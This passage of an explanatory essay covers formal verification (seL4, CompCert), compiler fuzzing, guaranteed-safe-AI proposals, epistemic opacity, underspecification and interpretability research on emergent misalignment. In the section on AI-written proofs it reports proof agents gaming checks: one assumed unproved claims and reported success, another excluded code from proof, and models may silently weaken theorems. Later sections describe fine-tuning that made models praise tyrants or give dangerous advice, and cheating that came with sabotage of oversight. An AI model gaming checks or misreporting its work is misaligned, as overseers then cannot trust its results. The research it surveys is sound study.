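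A process can look irregular and still have a shortcut. Given −2, Minsky's program never settles, but the thousandth value of R can be found without running a thousand passes. School trigonometry shows that each pass doubles an angle, so after n passes R equals √2 times the cotangent of 2ⁿ × 54.7356…°. Anyone who knows the angle to a little over 300 decimal places can calculate the thousandth value directly. "No shortcut" often means only that nobody has found one, so a designer who relies on the lack of a shortcut, or fears it, is depending on the current state of mathematics.

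### Proving a kernel correct

Formal verification seeks to prove mathematically, without running a program, that it meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. A proof can cover every input, while a test covers only one, so a proof can show the absence of bugs, which Edsger Dijkstra said testing could not do.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code always follows its specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler (hand-written machine instructions). The proof ran to 200,000 lines, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, estimates at 3,500 printed pages. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

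Much of the work went into proving invariants, statements that are true before and after every operation. An invariant of Minsky's loop is "V is never above zero after a pass." An invariant of seL4 is that every reference the kernel may use points to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and because each had to hold after every operation in the kernel, adding one feature could require the team to revisit them all.

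The proof took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The team estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need six person-years of proof. Changes that touched many parts of the kernel required a lot of new proof work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original effort. A new system call that only combined existing ones took less than a week.

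Before verification of the kernel's C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had turned up 16 defects. Verification found another 144. These figures aren't a fair comparison with testing, since nobody had set out to test the kernel exhaustively, but many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification that one would have expected ordinary use to expose.

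Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches (small, fast memories) and the hardware all worked correctly. They also conceded a cynic's point that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification was a third of the size of the code when both were written in the same notation, and was easier to reason about.

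Later work removed some of the assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe proofs that cover the machine code and the rules about which program may access what. The seL4 project reports on its proofs page that verified code has had no failure of functional correctness in more than 15 years. In the same period, the project found small defects in every class of unverified code, including start-up code and assumptions about compilers and hardware. This is the project's own record, but the contrast is informative because the same people wrote and tested both kinds of code.

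### Random tests of a proved compiler

The assumption that the compiler works was a large one. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program has only one correct meaning under the C standard. The researchers translated each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers, the odd one out was the suspect. The researchers therefore didn't need to know the correct output in advance.

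They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Most of the bugs were in GCC and LLVM, two widely used free compilers.

| Part of the compiler | Bugs in GCC | Bugs in LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, which reads the C text | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end, which makes the program faster | 49 | 75 |
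| Back end, which produces machine code | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

Many of the middle-end faults came from safety checks that allowed an optimization even when it changed the program's meaning. The existing test suites had missed these faults even though they ran the code. Adding 10,000 random programs raised the share of GCC's lines run by the tests from 75.1% to just 75.6%.

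One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation correct. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Csmith still found wrong translations in it. Six of the bugs were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. In one, CompCert wrongly evaluated whether −1 was less than or equal to a quantity that could only be 0 or 1. Two others came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the proof was valid only for a processor without that limit.

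Yang and colleagues found no errors in the proved middle end, where the other compilers had most trouble. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could find no wrong translations anywhere in the version then under development. Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so these results cover only part of the language. They are still strong evidence, because Csmith had found wrong translations in every other compiler they tested.

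### Two older objections

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, argued about it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, not because somebody has written out a formal proof. Proofs about programs, they said, will never earn that kind of trust because they are long and dull and nobody will want to read them. Real programs also change all the time, and each change calls for a new proof.

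De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read the proofs, as the 3,500 pages of seL4 proof script show. But machine checking has largely replaced the readers. Isabelle can export its proofs to a small, independent checker, so people need to trust only a short program. Their objection that programs keep changing has held up only in part. seL4's figures suggest that re-verification took little effort after small local changes but much more after far-reaching ones. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's own blog, repeated the finding about CompCert's middle end under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

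The social process still matters for specifications. A checker can confirm that a proof's conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody has to read the specification to notice if it describes the wrong thing.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract algorithm, but a running program is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee that a physical object will behave as its mathematical description prescribes. Complete certainty about a running program is therefore impossible, even in theory.

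This is correct, and Klein and colleagues say much the same when they list the hardware among their assumptions. Attackers have since broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of memory chips. But the argument applies equally to bridges and to program testing. An engineer who has proved the code correct knows where the remaining risks are and can spend the testing budget on them. The seL4 project does this and runs hundreds of tests for every change.

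### Have AI-written proofs lowered the cost?

Verified software has remained rare because proofs take so much work to write, but since 2025 language models have started to reduce that work. The post on machine-generated code describes how one of the developers of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a 7,800-line proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The developer wrote none of the proof, but pointed the model to the next task and occasionally explained the reasoning when it got stuck.

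In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write both the code and the proofs for a collection of security software. The proving tool checked 49,280 claims. One module took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls the comparison only illustrative. For most modules, the proofs rule out crashes and similar errors but do not show that the module computes the right result.

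Benchmark results are more mixed. The agent in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) proved 30.9% of a set of claims drawn from programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that general language models failed to prove a seL4 theorem whose human proof takes three steps, even after several rounds of error messages. The paper's own specialised system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark, but these theorems already existed, and human experts had already divided the work into provable pieces. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that common benchmarks leave out concurrency, where several activities overlap in time, and shared memory, both of which make real systems hard to verify.

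Writing proofs now takes much less work, at least for experts who know what they want proved. Most of the evidence for this comes from single projects reported by the people who ran them, but a checker has accepted the proofs themselves, so their correctness doesn't depend on those reports.

A program can pass a proof checker and still be wrong, because the proofs may not cover everything that matters. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the recipe for an encryption key. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake appeared when the first encrypted message failed against an independent program. Earlier, an agent that couldn't prove some claims had inserted a command to assume them and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof. The CertiRocq developer likewise warns that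 models may silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Now that proofs take less effort, more of the human work is reading specifications, where mistakes are harder for a machine to catch.

The usual kind of specification also doesn't cover some requirements. A program can compute the right answer and still leak a secret through how long it takes. Philipp had to test for this separately, and Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, lists protection against such leaks among the matters that seL4's verifiers urgently need to clarify.

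### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide guarantees of this kind. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

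They first argue that testing is weak. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, they write, but users got round its safeguards within a day. They also write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4%. The bridge comparison supports theory in general more than proof in particular, since bridge builders also rely on generous safety margins and on inspecting what they have built.

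Under the proposal, a verifier can check the system's output, such as a program it has written or a plan it proposes, without anyone having to understand the neural network. This avoids the huge number of cases inside the network. The AI-written proofs work this way, since only Claude's output was verified.

The specification is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. The same sentence about a dose of medicine may help one reader and injure another who takes a second drug, so the specification would need a detailed model of both readers. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

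A simpler stand-in for harm, such as a list of forbidden topics, is easy to check, but a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy it may find harmful ones. Learning the specification from examples of human choices doesn't remove this difficulty, because many sets of preferences would explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

Sceptics can add that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is sound, but the bound can fall quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the bound over a thousand steps is only about 37%. Keeping it at 99% would require an error probability of about one in 100,000, which somebody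 would have to justify from observation.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This argument seems weaker. The system's model may be in a form that no person can inspect and no verifier can use, and a system with a poor model may still do damage. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can dispute them. Someone who rejects the approach because its assumptions might be false has to explain why unstated assumptions would be better.

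The two sides come closest to agreeing about narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. The forbidden outcome in these cases is relatively easy to define, as it was for seL4, and the remaining doubts are mostly those Fetzer raised about hardware. They also propose household robots, but their outline of a specification for these includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" without defining that phrase formally.

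## Why the makers of a trained network can read every weight and still not know what it will do

Under the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier checks what a neural network produces, so nobody has to understand the network. Today's chatbots have no such verifier, so their makers depend on what they know about the networks. The makers have every weight and can record every number a network computes on the way to an answer. Years before today's chatbots, philosophers of science had explained how people can have all this information and still not understand a system.

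### Epistemic opacity

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys described computer simulations, such as climate models, as epistemically opaque because most of the steps from their starting conditions to their results are "not open to direct inspection and verification". In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

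Opacity is therefore always relative to a person and a time. When Minsky's square-root program is given −2, the changing values of R look like noise to a person watching them, until that person learns the rule about doubling an angle. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate, that opacity would disappear too.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to large language models. He argues that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an answer as the model produces it, and that they may not be able to follow them afterwards. One reader of his post objected that he didn't know how his refrigerator worked either. Another replied that what matters is whether the relevant experts can trace a failure to its cause. They usually can with refrigerators,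 and air-crash investigators often can by using flight recorders and wreckage. Schliesser complains that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder.

The developer of a language model can save the prompt, the random choices and every number in the network, which is a far more complete record than any aircraft carries. But unlike a crash investigator, the developer doesn't know what the record means.

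Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never says which elements of a process are relevant. A network can be described as a single step from prompt to answer, which anyone can know, or as billions of multiplications, hardly any of which seems relevant on its own. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits neural networks better, since their makers can look up any multiplication and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

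### The method, the code and the run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) separates three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in one run, with particular hardware and data.

A reader who recognises Newton's method in Minsky's program has functional transparency, and one who notices that the last line prints the wrong letter has structural transparency. To learn that the program made five passes for an input of 0.0001, someone has to work through that run or record it. People can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Creel mentions that cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of computers on balloon-borne telescopes. Nobody could find that fault by studying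 the algorithm or the code, because neither contains it.

A trained network involves two algorithms, the one that trains it and the one it carries out once trained. Engineers wrote the first and can log any run, but they usually don't know what algorithm the finished weights implement. Creel writes that a person could trace a picture through every unit of a small enough network and so predict how the network will classify it. The trace wouldn't explain why the network classified the picture correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

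For a large network, a person couldn't even complete the trace. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for each piece of a word it processes. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years per piece. Creel is right, though, that speed isn't the main obstacle, because even a complete and correct list of the products wouldn't explain what they were for.

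### Secrecy, randomness and size

Many companies keep their models' weights secret, and people sometimes call such models opaque for that reason. Creel is interested in systems that puzzle even skilled people with full access, so she sets aside secrecy and users' lack of technical skill. Publishing a model's weights does not make it any less opaque in this sense.

Randomness is also a separate problem from not understanding how a program works. A program that throws a die and prints the result is easy to understand, even though nobody can predict the result. A language model usually picks its words at random, but an engineer can make it always choose the most probable word. Its answers then become largely repeatable on the same hardware and software, but they are no easier to explain.

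Size makes opacity worse, but the two are different. A program that prints every number up to a trillion runs for a very long time but is easy to understand, while a small network can take experts a long time to work out. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a network with a single main layer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that it treated the numbers as rotations around a circle and added the angles using trigonometry. Nobody had chosen this method or knew that the network used it before they analysed its inner workings.

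Humphreys traces opacity to the limits of the people who study a system, which better tools or more training for researchers might overcome. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. Some networks can still be understood, as researchers showed by patiently working out how the circle-adding network does addition. But addition has a compact description, and nobody knows whether one exists for what a language model does when it gives advice about a marriage.

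### Turing's ignorant teacher

In 1950 Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Earlier in the paper, he had wanted to allow for engineers who build a working machine but cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was largely experimental. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby used almost the same word, "experimental", to describe machine learning.

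Developers can predict how well a network will do on average without understanding its weights, much as a teacher can predict a pupil's results mostly from the pupil's record. They set aside some of their examples at random, train the network on the rest, and then score it on the ones they set aside. If later inputs come from the same source as the examples, the network's average score on them should be about the same. But this method covers only averages, and only inputs of the same kind.

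Turing also described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He thought a random search would probably do better than a systematic one, since there was probably "a very large number of satisfactory solutions". For Turing, this abundance made a solution easier to find. It also means that a satisfied teacher doesn't know which solution she has got.

### Fifty networks with the same score

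In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that score about equally well on examples like the ones in training. Because the scores are too close to separate these networks, chance details of the training run determine which one the developers get.

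The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still healthy, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.25 if β is 0.5 and D is 4, and also if β is 0.3 and D is 20. Data from the first weeks therefore fit both pairs equally well, but the standard formula for the peak gives about 15% of the population infected at once with the first pair and about 53% with the second. Even with no errors in the data or the arithmetic, the forecast depends on where the fitting software happened to start. D'Amour's team found that models that fitted the early cases identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

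They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Each classified about 76% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The researchers also tested them on corrupted copies of those pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
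|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The fall in average accuracy was already well known. The new finding is in the last column: changing the seed made almost no difference on ordinary pictures but a large one on pixelated pictures. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures also gave little indication of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Average accuracy hides some of the variation too. On average, two of the networks gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, although their accuracy on ObjectNet was almost the same.

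The same thing happened with systems closer to practical use. Ten networks that looked for diabetic eye disease did about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras but differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A hundred versions of the language model BERT were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun referred to, but on sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, the correlation between their guesses and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The results for skin conditions were weaker, because most of the variation between patients' skin types could have been chance, and the researchers described that analysis as exploratory.

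Underspecification differs from a more familiar fault, in which the training data favour a wrong habit. For example, dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so a network that learns to rely on the ink will score well on photographs from clinics, and every well-trained network will tend to learn this habit. With underspecification, some of the networks may be perfectly good, but developers can't tell which from the usual score.

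These networks are old and small by current standards, and scale probably helps. A larger classifier in the study, trained on more data, gave different answers from its retrained copies less often, on 6% of ordinary pictures and 25% of the ObjectNet ones, but the gap between the two figures remained. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent, and adds that a network may do well under new conditions by accident.

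D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for the behaviour that matters, for example with pictures from the new camera. They also suggest building requirements into training, which need not lower the ordinary score. Both remedies require somebody to anticipate the change in conditions, such as the new camera.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a language model had gone wrong under conditions few people would have thought of. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected,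 about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as praise for tyrants, dangerous advice, or the view that AI should enslave humanity. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

The controls are the most informative part of the experiment. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on secure code, it stayed normal. In another version, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user explained that it was for a computer security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, although the text of the examples had hardly changed. So the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The model had evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would provide such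 code without a warning.

OpenAI researchers soon found that code wasn't necessary either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated questions in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one area made models broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make quick money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, although this may partly reflect the scoring, which excluded absurd replies as incoherent.

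A language model wrote the wrong answers used in training, and traces of a bad character in them might have caused the misalignment. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries far less information than a written answer, but rewarding wrong answers still produced misalignment. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", probably because the original model already contained some representation of it.

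The effect has limits. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Wrong answers written by people had a much weaker effect than those written by a model. After a model was trained on the insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that their tests could detect.

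Emergent misalignment also seems more consistent than the differences among the 50 classifiers, which depended on the seed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would teach one narrow fine-tuning task equally well without the bad character, but found no strong examples. The developers' training examples did not determine how the model should answer questions about money and politics, yet something in the model seems to have settled those answers in a fairly consistent way. Once somebody has seen a consistent side effect, it is easier to predict than one that depends on the seed, but Betley and colleagues discovered this one by accident.

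### Rules in plain English

Developers can try to settle what examples leave open by stating what they want in words. OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude. Developers use such documents in training and in judging the results. They are specifications in the ordinary sense, but they are written in English and have to cover any request a user might type.

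In October 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested how well such documents cover the situations a model may face, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took a list of more than 3,000 values and had a language model write over 300,000 requests in which two of those values conflict. They gave these requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured one value or the other. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

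Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things. But the researchers also compared five OpenAI models, all of which were supposed to follow OpenAI's document. On requests where these models disagreed strongly, all five broke the document's rules between 5 and 13 times as often as on other requests. Some of these rules conflict. For example, the document tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm, and both rules apply to a request that might or might not be innocent.

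The researchers then asked three leading models to judge whether answers complied with the document. The judges' agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement must come from the judges' mistakes, but they also interpreted the same sentences differently. Turner argued that a specification has the authority to correct the program, but it has little authority over a case if careful readers disagree about what it requires there.

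A longer document would settle some of these cases, but it would also contain more pairs of rules that might conflict, like the advice that programmers added to Teitelman's PILOT. Even if the document were perfect, the developers would still have to find out whether training had made the model follow it.

### Forecasting the loss and forecasting abilities

Developers can accurately predict a language model's loss before they train it. Loss is the average penalty the model receives for its predictions of the next word. The penalty is smaller when the model gave a higher probability to the word that actually came next, falling from about 0.69 at a probability of 50% to about 0.11 at 90%. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, with each tenfold increase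 cutting it by roughly 11%. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

It is much harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. The loss is an average over an immense number of words, most of which have nothing to do with any particular ability, so a model could learn long division while its loss hardly moved. Gains in different abilities arrive at different times, and the average smooths them out. Researchers can therefore forecast the loss without knowing which abilities will improve, just as an insurer can forecast next year's number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn.

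In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted the larger models' success by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps in ability often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time will solve about 0.1% of tasks. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When the scoring gave partial credit,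 many of the jumps became smooth curves.

This explains the shape of many of the jumps but doesn't make them harmless or easy to foresee. Someone who wants working software, or is worried about working malware, cares whether all ten steps are right. To forecast that, a developer has to choose in advance the right measure of progress on each step and know how errors combine. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) also reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below some threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

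Forecasts of particular abilities sometimes work. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems. Its report on GPT-4 also described a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed earlier data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on individual tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

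The dispute in 2026 is therefore narrower than it was in 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many jumps in ability depend on how the tests are marked, and Wei and colleagues were right that a person looking at small models may not foresee what larger ones can do. A developer planning a larger model can predict its loss with some confidence but should be much less sure about any one skill. The model's character is even harder to predict. In the insecure-code experiment, the loss measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code, not what it would say about tyrants.

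### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Their work might give developers the understanding that examples, documents and forecasts don't. Emergent misalignment has become one of their most closely studied cases, and it gives a fair idea of how much progress they have made.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside GPT-4o when it began to behave badly. Each layer of the network passes on numbers called activations, but individual activations rarely mean anything a person would recognise. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of 2.1 million. For example, if a layer had only two activations, 2 and 6, and the dictionary contained the feature (1, 3), the autoencoder could record the pair as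 two units of that feature.

The researchers compared the features' strength before and after the harmful fine-tuning, on 44 test questions, and picked out 1,000 of those that had grown most. They added each feature to the activations of the ordinary GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned, and subtracted features from misaligned models to see whether the answers recovered. They kept the interventions weak enough for at least 90% of the answers to stay coherent. Ten features passed both tests. To interpret them, the researchers read the passages of text that activated each one most. They named the most powerful one "toxic persona", and it was active in every misaligned model they examined.

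This fits what the controls suggested. In most of the text a model has learned from, a person who hands over dangerous code or bad medical advice without warning of the danger is a bad character. The easiest way for training to make such answers more likely may be to strengthen a character that the model already represents, and whose views extend beyond code. There is some evidence for this from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. After training on wrong answers, some of them occasionally described themselves in that working as a "bad boy" or as "AntiGPT".

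*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* went further in 2026 by intervening during fine-tuning. The researchers found a small set of directions in the original model that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common. They removed those directions from the activations at every training step. For example, to remove the direction (1, 3) from the activations (4, 2), one subtracts (1, 3), which leaves (3, −1), a pair with no component in that direction. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to a model that had never had the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

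They also removed the same directions from the changes that training made to the weights. This had almost no effect, and 26.6% of answers were still misaligned. The result seems to count against a rival explanation, that the broad misalignment is just a by-product of training on the narrow task changing weights that also govern unrelated behaviour.

Other researchers have found gaps in the persona account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of persona features in four openly available models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories did not reliably produce the misalignment, but training on questions and answers that the researchers had generated from the same material did. Perhaps a model has to learn to act as a villain in the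 assistant's role, rather than just read about villains. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that none of the current explanations is likely to generalise, because they depend so heavily on particular training sets.

Researchers have become somewhat better at each of the things that understanding a model is supposed to let them do. The toxic persona feature lets them change a model's behaviour in either direction and gives them an explanation that a person can follow. Wang and colleagues also used it to separate the misaligned models in their collection from the normal ones, even with a single question. Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions a model would answer badly afterwards. But building that kind of predictor requires first fine-tuning a model and scoring its answers.

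In most of this work, too, the researchers knew what had gone wrong and looked for its cause, which is very different from predicting a new model's failures from its weights. They chose about one feature in 2,000 for closer study by comparing the original model with models they already knew to be misaligned. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which builds sparse autoencoders itself, reported that simpler methods had done better at detecting harmful requests, and gave the technique a lower priority.

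### Does interpretation have to start from behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that much interpretability research starts with a model's internals when it should start with its behaviour. They focus on claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions, which researchers support by finding an internal pattern that plays the right role. A typical method is to train a small classifier, or probe, on a model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. If the probe can then sort new sentences, the researchers infer that the model represents truth.

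Friedman and Duede object that several things could explain the probe's success. The pattern might stand for "what most people think" or "what experts say", which would match the labels nearly as well. One early probe for truth failed when other researchers gave it sentences containing "not". Even a pattern that did track truth might not be a belief. During a trial, a barrister can accept that her client is innocent, and act on it, without believing it. We can tell acceptance from belief by changing the circumstances, such as raising the stakes or talking to her outside court, and seeing whether she still says the same thing. A probe applied to one kind of sentence in one setting can't make this distinction.

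Friedman and Duede's other example comes from work on how Claude writes rhymes. Researchers found that internal features for a rhyming word, such as "hat", were active before Claude reached the end of the line. They also found signs that an alternative, "cat", was influencing the wording. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this influence as evidence that the model doesn't commit to a plan as people do. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan that leaves a fallback open. Both readings fit the same internal evidence, and deciding between them requires observing a wider range of behaviour.

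They recommend studying models as biologists study animals, across many conversations, tools and kinds of pressure, and only then looking for the mechanism. Borrowing an example from neuroscience, they argue that nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. They still want researchers to look inside models, but they expect that work to provide the smaller part of the explanation.

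Friedman and Duede quote an earlier counterargument by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people but have "perfect internal access" to the models. On its own, this is a weak answer to the problem of opacity, which is that people can have all of a model's numbers and not know what they mean.

A better reply is that the 50 image classifiers performed almost equally well on ordinary pictures, but this didn't show what they would do with pixelated ones. Observing a model in more settings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because there are always more settings. Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as a virtue. Their method is also weaker if the model can detect that someone is testing it. Evidence from inside the model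 can help in these cases because it doesn't depend entirely on testers having tried the right question. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment caused by a training procedure before their test questions did.

Still, the feature is useful as a warning only because the researchers had tied it to behaviour. They looked for it after the models' answers had gone wrong, and confirmed its role by adding or subtracting it and seeing how the answers changed. Otherwise they would not have known which of the 2.1 million features to watch. Friedman and Duede are right that an interpretation needs this kind of grounding. Once it has that grounding, developers can use it to detect problems their tests have missed, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already seen.

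## What a finite set of tests can reveal

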